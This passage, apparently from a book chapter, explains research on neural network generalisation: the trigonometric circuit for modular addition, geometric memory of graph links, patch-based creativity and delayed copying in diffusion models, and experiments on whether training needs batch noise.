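2. Add the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees.
3. Turn the result back into a number. An angle of 60 degrees is 2 on the clock.

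The full turn drops out without any special instruction, which is why a circle suits this kind of arithmetic. The network has no direct way to handle an angle, so it represents each one by its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle. The angle 240° becomes (−0.5, −0.87) and 180° becomes (−1, 0). Two identities from school trigonometry then give the point for the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

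sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The cosine of 240° + 180° is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. Those are the coordinates of the point at 60°.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the angle of the sum. The cosine is 1 when the gap is zero and smaller for any other gap on the clock. For 8 + 6, the candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

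With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3.2 degrees apart, and the right answer would beat the next one by less than 0.002. The network gets round this by using five circles at once and adding up the scores. On a circle with frequency k, the step from one number to the next is k times 360/113 degrees, and this network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2. (In the real network some circles count for more than others.)

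The embedding, the table of weights that turns each symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the sines and cosines. The attention and feed-forward layers combine them according to the identities, and the output weights compute the scores. The training examples contained no angles, circles or cosines, and nobody programmed these steps.

### Removing parts of the network

A regular pattern in the weights doesn't prove that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents the word. They argue that finding out how a network works requires changing parts of it and seeing what happens.

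When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, the loss rose sharply, and when they removed everything except the five, it fell by 70%. They also found ten directions in the feed-forward layer's activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, on which the output seemed to depend. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing only them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

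In another test, the researchers replaced 433 of the layer's 512 units with simple trigonometric formulas. The accuracy did not change and the loss rose by only 3%. This evidence is unusually strong because it shows that the trigonometric parts are necessary and nearly sufficient. The improvement after some removals suggests that the other parts, perhaps left over from memorisation, had become a hindrance.

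Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar results when they changed the network's depth, the modulus or the share of the table used for training. Other researchers, however, have trained networks that add by different methods.

### How the method replaced the stored answers

The same removals can show when the method appeared. At many points in the training run, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did on its training examples without the five frequencies, and how well it did on the task with only those frequencies. The run fell into three phases:

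- Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples). The network came to fit its examples without using the five frequencies.
- Circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The ordinary scores on training and unseen examples barely moved, but removing the frequencies did more and more damage. The trigonometric method was taking over from the stored answers.
- Cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The network lost what remained of the stored answers, and its loss on unseen examples suddenly dropped.

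So the sudden success came at the end of a long, gradual change. The storage claim describes this network fairly well at epoch 1,400, when it could do little more than return answers it had been shown. By epoch 14,000 it no longer fits, although the training examples had not changed.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to the training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights stay large only if they keep reducing the loss. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so it gradually replaces them. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, since Power and colleagues saw late success on division without it.

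A shortage of storage doesn't explain the change either, although Morris and colleagues suggested that such a shortage pushes language models to generalise. Judging by its dimensions, the network of Nanda and colleagues has about 227,000 weights. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, the lowest capacity measured so far, it could store about 180,000 bits. The answers to all the training sums take up only 26,000 bits, and the answers to the entire table take up 87,000.

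### Facts arranged like a map

Addition follows a rule, so it is perhaps unsurprising that training can find it. But facts such as the order of stations on a railway line have to be learned, because they can't be worked out from other facts. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) studies what networks do with facts of this kind.

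Their main task used a graph, a set of points joined by links. It resembles a railway system in which many lines of equal length leave one central station and never meet again. The researchers trained transformers on two kinds of example:

- Single links. Given one station, the network had to name a neighbouring one. These examples covered every link in the system.
- Routes. Given the last station on a line, the network had to name the first station after the centre. These examples covered only 75% of the lines.

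The network then had to name the first station on each of the remaining lines. It had seen every link on those lines, but never their first and last stations together. On systems with up to 50,000 stations, its accuracy was as high as 100%. The accuracy of random guessing would be one divided by the number of lines.

This is hard to explain if the network stores links in a lookup table. It would have to look up the neighbour of the last station, then the neighbour of that one, and so on, up to ten times, before answering. Such chains are very hard for networks to learn when training scores only the final answer, because a chain with one wrong step scores no better than a chain with every step wrong. Transformers fail at a version of this task in which the prompt lists the links, even on tiny graphs.

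Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of storing links. In the simplest case, the score that the network gives to station v as a neighbour of station u is one of these:

lookup table: score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric memory: score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Here Φ(u) is the embedding of station u, the list of numbers that represents it. In a lookup table, the embeddings are arbitrary labels, and the weights W record which stations occurred together. In a geometric memory, the embeddings act as positions on a map, and stations that are close together get a high score.

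Suppose that training has placed every station on the red line near the point (1, 0) and every station on the blue line near (0, 1). The dot product of the points for the first and last red stations is then about 1, while the dot product for the last red station and the first blue station is about 0. No example linked the first and last red stations directly, but each station lies close to its neighbours, so the whole line ends up in one place and one comparison replaces ten lookups.

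The trained networks contained such a map. The embeddings of the first and last stations on a line were closer to each other than to those of stations on other lines. The map also formed when the researchers left out the route examples and trained only on single links, so no training example required it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues write that a geometric memory, unlike a lookup table, has "synthesized novel information" from facts scattered across the data.

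The researchers tested several obvious explanations for why the networks learned a map, and rejected them. The networks had room for a lookup table, and small ones learned one when the researchers froze the embeddings. A lookup table was also easier to find, taking two training steps on a small graph where the map took about 100. The map saved little storage, since a lookup table needed at most about twice as much. A simplified network provided a partial explanation. Its embeddings lined up with the leading eigenvectors of the table of links, which are mathematical directions that reflect the large-scale shape of a graph. Researchers still don't know why larger networks learn a map when a lookup table would do.

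The evidence comes from artificial graphs and small and medium-sized networks, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not assume that it applies to ordinary language. On the large graphs, the networks had to be trained on each link in both directions to avoid the reversal curse.

A related result suggests that feed-forward layers can do more than act as key-value memories. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings of subjects with attributes. The facts were stored in the embeddings, and the feed-forward part learned to select whichever attribute the question required. When the researchers froze that part and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings, it handled new pairings with no further training, which a store of the old facts could not have done.

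### Was the method already in the data?

Someone who regards networks as stores of knowledge has a good reply. People chose the task, supplied correct sums, built a network that multiplies and adds, and included weight decay, which favours solutions with small weights. Together these choices implied the trigonometric method, which mathematicians already knew. On this view, training reveals a method that was already implied, much as a chemical bath reveals the picture already on a film.

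Research on how the method forms gives this reply considerable support. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, showed that in a simple two-layer network, frequencies compete inside each unit during training, and the one that was strongest and best aligned in the starting weights comes to dominate. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily find the trigonometric method just because the method would work, and traces the frequencies to statistics of the training data.

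In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) replaced the network with 17 particles, one for each number modulo 17, that moved under simple forces. Some forces pulled pairs with the same sum together and pushed pairs with different sums apart, and another aligned them along lines through the centre. The particles settled into the same circles and grids as the numbers in a trained network. At one setting, 17 of 100 simulations ended in a circle, compared with 18 of 100 training runs at one level of weight decay. If a few forces can produce the circle, we don't need to suppose that training has a mysterious creative power.

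Multiplication shows how easily an observer can be too impressed. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 turns multiplication into addition by means of discrete logarithms. These work like ordinary logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, every number except zero is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents 2 and 3 and gets 3⁵, which is 5. (Indeed 2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7.)

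Power and colleagues had already pointed out that, with zero left out, a multiplication table modulo a prime number is an addition table with the symbols renamed. A network that receives arbitrary symbols can't distinguish the two. In both cases, it has to learn the order of the symbols around the circle. Learning that order for multiplication looks like discovering logarithms only to a person who knows which numbers the symbols stand for.

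Even so, the reply depends on an ambiguity in the word "implied". The training sums do not logically imply the rest of the table, because the other 8,900 or so entries could be filled in any way without contradicting them. The sums lead to the right entries only when combined with a training procedure that favors some solutions over others. People supplied the procedure too, but concluding that they therefore supplied the method relies on the assumption that Turing rejected.

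Networks trained on the table for x³ + xy² + y only memorised answers, even when they saw up to 95% of the entries. The rule for this table determines every entry as strictly as addition does, so training doesn't always produce a method that the data imply. The photograph comparison fails here, because a developing bath brings out whatever is on the film, whereas training sometimes produces a general method and sometimes doesn't.

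The reply's other claim, that mathematicians already knew the method, is much harder to dispute. The angle identities are in every trigonometry textbook, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as familiar to anyone who has learned to read a clock. As with the imaginary network that works out Pythagoras's theorem, the data didn't state the method, but people already knew it. The same goes for the railway maps, since anyone with the list of links could have traced each line by hand.

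One small exception is a "previously undescribed" procedure that Zhong and colleagues found in some networks they trained on modular addition. It works with the midpoint between two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. This procedure may well be new to the world, although a new way to add small numbers isn't very useful.

These cases support one part of the training claim, that networks can acquire working methods nobody specified. They also show that this part doesn't depend on the claim's other premise, that nobody can explain how a trained network gets its answers. Nanda and colleagues could say that training had produced a method only because they had explained the network almost completely, which is far more than anyone has managed for a large language model.

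## How do image generators make pictures they were never shown?

An image generator that did its training task perfectly could only copy its training images, so every new picture depends on the network doing the task imperfectly. This differs from the networks that learned modular addition, which got their training sums right both when they had only stored the answers and after they had found a method. For small image generators, researchers can now predict quite accurately which new pictures will result.

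### From noise to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a program takes an image from the training set, adds random noise to every pixel and feeds the result to a network. The network should output the clean image, and the loss is the squared difference between its actual output and that image. The program repeats this with many images and many levels of noise, from a light grain to complete static.

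The generator starts from pure noise. The network estimates the clean image, the program moves the noisy picture a small way towards that estimate, and the cycle repeats, often for 20 to 250 steps. The first estimates are blurry because a very noisy picture is consistent with almost any image, and detail appears as the noise falls. In a common version, only the starting noise is random, so the same noise always produces the same picture.

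### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

Suppose that a noisy image y came from one of the training images, but there is no record of which one. The output with the lowest average squared error is then an average of all the training images, weighted by how likely each is to be the source. Leaving out a rescaling that many models use, it is

best output = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

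Here the xᵢ are the training images, ‖y − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences between y and xᵢ, and σ is the strength of the noise.

Suppose a training set contains two one-pixel images, one black (−1) and one white (+1), and a noisy pixel has the value 0.3. When the noise level σ is 1, white gets a weight of 0.65 and black 0.35, so the best output is 0.29, a grey. When σ is 0.3, white gets a weight of 0.999 and the output is almost pure white. As the noise falls, the nearest training image gets nearly all the weight, and each step towards it raises its weight further, so the process ends on a training image.

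This ideal denoiser fits the storage claim exactly, because it keeps every example and answers by weighted comparison, much like the kernel machines Domingos had in mind. Trained generators usually don't behave like this. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Bertrand and colleagues that a generator produces new images precisely when its network fails to fit the optimum.

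A denoiser's errors alone can't explain why its pictures are good. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, separate novelty, the absence of copying, from fidelity, which is how well the output matches real images. A generator of pure noise would have perfect novelty but no fidelity. An explanation must also show why an imperfect denoiser so often produces images with both.

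### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, traced the failure to the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. This has two consequences:

- Locality. The output at each pixel depends only on a limited window of pixels around it.
- Equivariance. If the input shifts to the left, the output shifts with it, so a patch gets the same treatment wherever it is. (Near the edges this breaks down, because networks usually surround the image with zeros.)

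They then worked out the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. It is the ideal denoiser again, with patches in place of whole images. At each step it does the following for every pixel:

1. Take the square patch of the noisy picture around the pixel.
2. Compare it with every patch of the same size in the training set, from any image and any position.
3. Weight each training patch by its similarity, using the same exponential rule as before.
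4. Move the pixel towards the weighted average of the central pixels of those patches.

Each pixel has its own set of weights, so distant parts of a picture can end up matching patches from different training images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, each pixel of the final picture equals the central pixel of the training patch most similar to that pixel's surroundings.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two. A denoiser that works with patches of 3 by 3 pixels can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. In a picture 32 pixels wide (treating the left and right edges as joined), colouring each of the 16 pairs of adjacent columns black or white already gives 2¹⁶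 = 65,536 pictures from two examples.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a U-Net, on four sets of tiny images. They gave each network and the patch formula the same 100 samples of starting noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel using r², which is 1 when the two sets of pixel values rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the median r² for the patch formula and for the ideal denoiser, which can only copy its training images.

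| Training images | ResNet, patches | ResNet, copying | U-Net, patches | U-Net, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The result for clothing is less convincing than it looks because even the copying formula reaches 0.80 there. The gap on CIFAR-10 is much more convincing. For the U-Net trained on faces, the best match came from a version of the formula that takes patches only from the same position in the training images, presumably because eyes and mouths are in similar places in most of the photographs.

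The networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same errors when it started from the same noise. Late in the process, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of a picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs are forming elsewhere.

Kamb and Ganguli could not predict the best patch size, which shrinks as the noise falls, so they measured it from the trained networks. The rest of the theory follows from the training images and the two restrictions. Kamb told Quanta Magazine that creativity was "automatic" once locality was imposed.

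### Where the restriction comes from

A U-Net's window can cover all of such a small image, so its design does not force it to use small patches. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that locality comes from the statistics of the images rather than the network's design. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) found that equivariance was unnecessary in its experiments.

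Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither locality nor the data alone is enough to explain the new images. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and started each from the same noise. The versions differed in part in their number of pooling layers, which shrink the image in stages and so widen the window. The standard version has three and produced fairly realistic new faces. With four, the network mostly copied its training images, and with two it produced badly distorted images. Reducing the number of channels (the separate grids of numbers that each layer computes) blurred the faces, although the window stayed the same size.

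They also tested networks without locality, in which all the information about an image had to pass through a narrow middle layer. With 1,000 units in that layer, the network copied its 1,000 training images. With 500 or 100 units, it produced new but less detailed pictures. So narrowing the layer can prevent copying, as a small window does.

These experiments suggest that the training data alone doesn't explain the new pictures, because the training images were the same throughout. The experiments used few images and weren't designed to produce high-quality pictures, so they can't show how much each design choice matters in a commercial generator. But they are strong evidence that the network's design largely determines what kind of new picture appears, and that most designs would produce bad ones.

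### Separate training sets, the same new face

If image generators built new pictures from particular stored images, we would expect two networks with no training images in common to produce different pictures. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this with photographs of faces. They removed duplicates, divided the photographs into non-overlapping sets, trained one U-Net on each set and started both from the same noise.

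- With 1 to 100 images in each set, each network produced near-copies of its own training images.
- With 1,000, the pictures resembled a training image but had distorted regions.
- With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled anything in either training set.

When trained on 100,000 images, the networks also removed noise from unseen photographs as well as they did from their training images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude that with a training set this large, the result no longer depends on which photographs it contains. Dai and Gifford make a related point in the title of their 2026 paper, *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, which *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) cites.

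This finding rules out a simple version of the storage claim, in which each output comes from a few particular images. But it is probably compatible with the patch theory. Two sets of 100,000 faces probably contain a similar range of small patches, so a patch formula could build almost the same face from either set.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues give a different explanation of what the networks have in common. They found that a trained denoiser in effect splits a noisy image into wave-like patterns that follow its outlines and fill its even areas. It keeps the patterns that are strong compared with the noise and shrinks the rest. The networks partly kept using these patterns even on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better, so the preference seems to come from the network and its training procedure. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports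 this account for convolutional networks but reports that transformers do not appear to share the preference. This is a serious gap because some image generators are now transformers.

### Copying comes later

A generator's design does not always prevent copying. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) show that the length of training also matters. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small grey images of faces and periodically checked the quality of the generated pictures and the share that were copies. They counted a picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

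For a network with 4 million weights, two times stood out:

- τ_gen, when the pictures become good. This was about 100,000 training steps, however many images there were.
- τ_mem, when copying begins. This was about 300 steps for every image in the training set.

With 1,000 images, copying would therefore start at about step 300,000, so stopping training between steps 100,000 and 300,000 would produce good new faces. With 10,000 images, copying would start at about step 3 million. With fewer than about 330 images, the network would start copying before its pictures were good.

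Copying starts later with a larger training set. The delay grew in the same way when every step used all the training images, so it isn't merely because each image comes up less often. Bonnaire and colleagues explain it by the shape of the ideal denoiser. One part of it is smooth and nearly the same for any large set of faces, while another part is jagged and specific to the training images. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the jagged part takes longer to learn when there are more images. Doubling the width of the network halved the time it took to learn each part. If the training set is large enough, the network has too few weights to represent the jagged part and never copies, however long training lasts.

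This is the reverse of the order in modular addition, where the network first stored the answers and later came to rely on the general method. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found the same order as Bonnaire and colleagues, with generalisation before memorisation. Its widest networks had memorised more than 95% of their data within 4,000 passes through the training set, while its narrowest had barely reached 10% after 100,000. More training therefore doesn't always turn stored examples into a general method, and in a diffusion model it can do the opposite.

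Marion and Wu repeated such tests on CIFAR-10 with up to 16,384 images and networks of 3 million to 201 million weights. Larger training sets again delayed copying. Larger networks copied sooner but produced better pictures before copying began. Marion and Wu consider it "largely resolved" that large generators seldom copy because their makers stop training long before copying would begin. They think the deeper question is what a network learns before that point. In their main example, the gap between generated and real images shrank, grew and then shrank again before copying began, which no theory they knew of had predicted.

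*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* says it is unresolved whether diffusion models "truly generalise at all". *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports that leading diffusion models remove noise better from training images than from unseen ones, and that this advantage grows with training time and model size even when the outputs are not copies. Morris and colleagues found that language models similarly retained traces of passages they could not reproduce.

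### How often generators copy

Copying is uncommon in large generators, but it does happen. *Safer Prompts* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI trained on about 2.3 billion captioned images. The researchers generated 5,000 pictures from captions in the training data and selected the captions whose pictures scored above 0.85 for similarity to a training image. They later made 20,100 pictures from these captions, 75 for each caption under each of four conditions. This implies that they selected 67 captions, or about 1.3% of the original 5,000.

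*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) reports a copy rate of 7.4, presumably a percentage, for the closely related Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three other systems had rates of 5.3, 3.2 and 2.6, and the lowest was for the paper's own method for reducing copying. These figures come from the paper's own detector, with a fixed threshold and a fixed gallery of reference images, so they are not comparable with the 1.3%.

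Neither figure measures how often an ordinary user gets a copy. Typing an exact training caption makes copying more likely, and searching only part of the training data, as *Safer Prompts* did, can miss copies. An average can also hide a few near-copies when most outputs don't resemble any training image, so *FPAN* (2025), which proposes another way to reduce copying, looks only at the most similar 5% of outputs.

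### Is it only recombination?

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a philosophical essay, takes the patch theory as proof that the apparent originality of image generators comes from mixing and matching pieces of the training data. That is a fair description of small convolutional networks, and it fits what Boden called combinational creativity. But such recombination is enough to make pictures that are not in the training data. The patch formula is simply a store of every training patch, with no trained weights, yet it produced thousands of images from two.

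The formula is just as much a problem for the training claim, which treats a network's success on new cases as a sign that training created a method. Without any training, the formula produces nearly the same pictures, including the three-legged trousers. Training seems to have contributed the changing size of the patches and a compact way to carry out the comparisons. The pictures are new even though Kamb and Ganguli could calculate them closely from the training images and the starting noise.

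The essay also claims that attention layers, which combine information from distant parts of an image, do not replace this mechanism, but the evidence for that is weaker. Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicted the pictures made by a U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copying. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to have formed a recognisable object from the predicted mosaic. In another group, the pictures were coherent but looked little like the predictions.

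In *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. Their analysis suggests that attention makes local features consistent across the whole image, and they confirmed this on a specially made dataset. Kamb and Ganguli leave a full quantitative theory of attention to future work, so we don't yet know whether the objects in these more coherent images are also mosaics of some kind.

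## Does training need randomness?

The training claim is that chance helps select a network's final weights. A bolder version is that chance is the source of whatever is new in them. Researchers can test the bolder version by removing the random choices one at a time and checking whether the network still learns. The networks that learned modular addition are already evidence against it. Nanda and colleagues used all the training sums at every step, so they didn't choose batches at random, and the networks still learned the trigonometric method. But those networks were tiny, and many researchers have thought that larger ones benefit from random batches.

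### Noise from small batches

Suppose a training set has four examples, and their gradients for one weight are 1, 3, −2 and 6. The average is 2, so with a step size of 0.1, a step that uses all four examples lowers the weight by 0.2. A program that uses batches of two gets one of six averages instead:

| Gradients in the batch | Average | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −2 | −0.5 | +0.05 |
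| 3 and −2 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | −0.2 |
| −2 and 6 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 1 and 6 | 3.5 | −0.35 |
| 3 and 6 | 4.5 | −0.45 |

The mean of the six averages is 2, which is the gradient for the whole training set, but the first batch moves the weight the wrong way. Batch noise is the difference between a batch's gradient and the gradient for the whole training set. Here it ranges from -2.5 to 2.5. Larger batches have less noise, and a batch that contains every example has none.

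Engineers use small batches mainly because a step that uses 128 images takes far less computation than one that uses 50,000 and is usually good enough. The idea that the noise also improves the finished network came from thinking about which solution training reaches.

### Why noise might help

A large network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the training examples perfectly, but some do much better than others on new cases. If each setting is a point on a landscape and the loss is the height at that point, training moves downhill into a valley, which may be narrow or wide.

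Noise raises the loss much more in a narrow valley than in a wide one. Suppose the loss is 50w² in the narrow valley and 0.5w² in the wide one, so both have their bottom at w = 0. With a step size of 0.1, batch noise of 2.5 would move the weight 0.25 away from the bottom. That raises the loss by about 3.1 in the narrow valley and 0.03 in the wide one. Repeated noise could push the weights out of narrow valleys and leave them in wide ones.

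Two papers from 2017 give this picture a mathematical form. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* describes how SGD with a constant step size first moves toward a low point and then bounces around near it. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* compares SGD to a particle jostled by heat, with more noise corresponding to a higher temperature. The comparison is inexact because the noise in SGD varies with location and direction.

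Wide valleys should be good places to end up, because new data change the landscape slightly and a small shift matters less on a wide floor. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, adds that such solutions are easier to compress. A weight that can vary a lot without harm needs only a few digits to record. But width is an unreliable measure, because doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it usually leaves every answer unchanged but changes how steep the landscape is. Wilson accepts that one can construct flat solutions that generalise no better than sharp ones, but does not think the link between flatness and generalisation is an accident.

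The best-known evidence for the theory is a 2016 study by Keskar and colleagues. They found that training with large batches led to narrower valleys and worse results on unseen cases.

### Training without batch noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) set out to match SGD without batch noise. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With batches of 128, it classified 95.70% of unseen images correctly. When they used all 50,000 images in every step and kept the other settings the same, accuracy fell to 75.42%.

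A gap of 20 points looks like excellent evidence for noise. But both runs went through the images 300 times, which meant 117,000 steps with small batches and only 300 with the full set. The settings had also come from years of work on small batches. Geiping and colleagues changed the full-batch procedure in stages:

1. They trained for 3,000 steps and raised the step size more gently at the start. Accuracy rose to 87.36%.
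2. They limited how far a single step could move the weights, which brought it to 93.85%.
3. They added a penalty for steep slopes and doubled the step size, which brought it to 95.54%.
4. They calculated the penalty on groups of 32 images instead of 128, and reached 95.68%.

The penalty came from earlier theoretical work, which had found that SGD behaves approximately as if its loss had an extra term:

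loss + (step size / 4) × average of ‖gradient on a group‖²

The groups are fixed small sets of training examples. If two groups have gradients of 2 and 2, the average square is 4. If they have −0.5 and 4.5, the average gradient is still 2 but the average square is 10.25. The penalty therefore favours weights that suit all the groups over weights that suit some well and others badly. When the researchers added the penalty to ordinary SGD, accuracy hardly changed (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already had much the same effect.

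Training was still partly random because the program randomly flipped and cropped each image before using it. Geiping and colleagues replaced these random changes with ten altered versions of every image, made in advance and kept fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged set. The full-batch run involved no random choices after the program had drawn the starting weights.

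Other results in the same study suggest that the benefit of small batches comes from using small groups of real examples, whose gradients differ in informative ways, and much less from choosing those groups at random. Small batches gave 95.70%, and still gave 95.25% when they came in the same order on every pass through the data. Adding simple random noise to the full gradient gave only 61.41% or 79.25%, depending on the type of noise.

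One fair objection is that the penalty deliberately restores an effect that SGD produces without it. The experiment shows that a network can generalise just as well without batch noise, at least on this kind of task, but not that the noise has no effect in ordinary training. The same recipe matched or beat SGD on three other image classifiers and fell slightly short on a fourth. It was also far slower than SGD, and Geiping and colleagues do not recommend it for practical use.

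### Examples seen only once

All these runs went through the same images hundreds of times. Large language models mostly see each piece of text only once, and the case that training needs noise is even weaker for them. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) directly compared training on repeated data with training that sees each example once. The networks included a small, 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 trained on web text and a ResNet-18 trained on 5 million synthetic images.

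When the researchers repeated a small part of the data many times, larger batches lowered the loss faster at first but then got stuck, and smaller batches produced a better network in the end. When each example appeared only once, smaller batches lost this advantage, and the networks trained with larger batches had lower loss after any given number of steps. This comparison deliberately ignores that each step takes more calculation with a larger batch, so small batches can still achieve more with the same amount of calculation.

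Vyas and colleagues also tested whether noise had led training to a different solution. They trained the language model with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps and then switched to batches of 512. The loss dropped sharply, and its curve then closely followed that of a run that had used batches of 512 throughout, apart from a shift in time. They also compared the probabilities that the networks gave to possible answers. After the switch, the network differed from one trained only on large batches about as much as two large-batch networks with different starting weights differed from each other.

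Vyas and colleagues call the route training would take without noise the "golden path", and describe SGD as taking noisy steps along it. They found this only for training on fresh data. On repeated data, noise can change the final network as well as the speed of training.

### Picking networks at random

The opposite experiment keeps the randomness and removes gradient descent. In a procedure called guess and check, a program draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training examples, and repeats this until a network gets them right. Chiang and colleagues published such experiments in 2023, and Wilson describes the resulting networks as competitive with those trained by SGD.

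If almost any random network that fits the examples also does well on new cases, then most such networks must give similar answers, and it hardly matters which one the program draws. This suggests that chance is not what creates something new.

They might well be similar, because simple behaviour can come from many more settings of the weights than complicated behaviour. Suppose a unit's sum is negative for every input, so that it always outputs zero. The weights leading out of it then have no effect. If there are ten of these weights and each can be +1 or −1, all 1,024 combinations give networks that behave identically. A network that needs every unit doesn't have these interchangeable settings. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the guess-and-check result held with a different loss function, but not with a type of network designed to have no bias towards simple answers. So the guesses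 seem to have been good because of the network's design rather than the random selection.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked whether ordinary training has the same preference. For each of several tasks with two possible answers, they trained between 10,000 and 1 million networks with SGD or a variant, each from new random weights, and counted how often each set of answers on a test set came up. Then they estimated how often each set would come up if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training examples.

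The two frequencies matched closely, although the probabilities of different sets of answers varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the preference for simple, accurate solutions. Batch size and training method made smaller differences. Their estimates for random networks relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so a direct count would be useful.

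### Random picks against gradient descent

By 2025 some researchers regarded the matter as largely settled. Wilson wrote that, contrary to common belief, the biases of stochastic training are "not necessary for generalization". He argued that settings that work on both the training data and new data vastly outnumber those that fit the training data but fail on new data. He compared a large network to a formula with powers of x up to x¹⁵ and a penalty that grows with the power. Given points on a straight line, the formula settles on a straight line even though it could fit much wilder curves, and this preference for simplicity involves no randomness.

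But part of Wilson's evidence was the guess-and-check result, which others had already challenged. In 2024, Peleg and Hein found that random guesses did worse than SGD, and attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set the starting weights and scaled the loss. Peleg and Hein's own tests used at most 32 training examples, each with two possible answers, because guessing quickly becomes impractical as examples are added. Coin flips would get all 32 answers right about once in 4.3 billion tries.

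Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, went further with a method that didn't depend on lucky guesses. They used networks in which every weight is +1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, so there were 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks. A program moved between possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and was less likely to accept a move towards scores it had already visited often. How much it had to correct for each score to visit them all equally showed how common that score was. From this the researchers could work out what a typical network that fitted the training images would score on 10,000 test images. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

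They compared the result with gradient training, both in small batches and with the full training set at every step. The table gives the percentage of test images that their basic network classified correctly.

| Images | Number in training | Random pick | SGD | Full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
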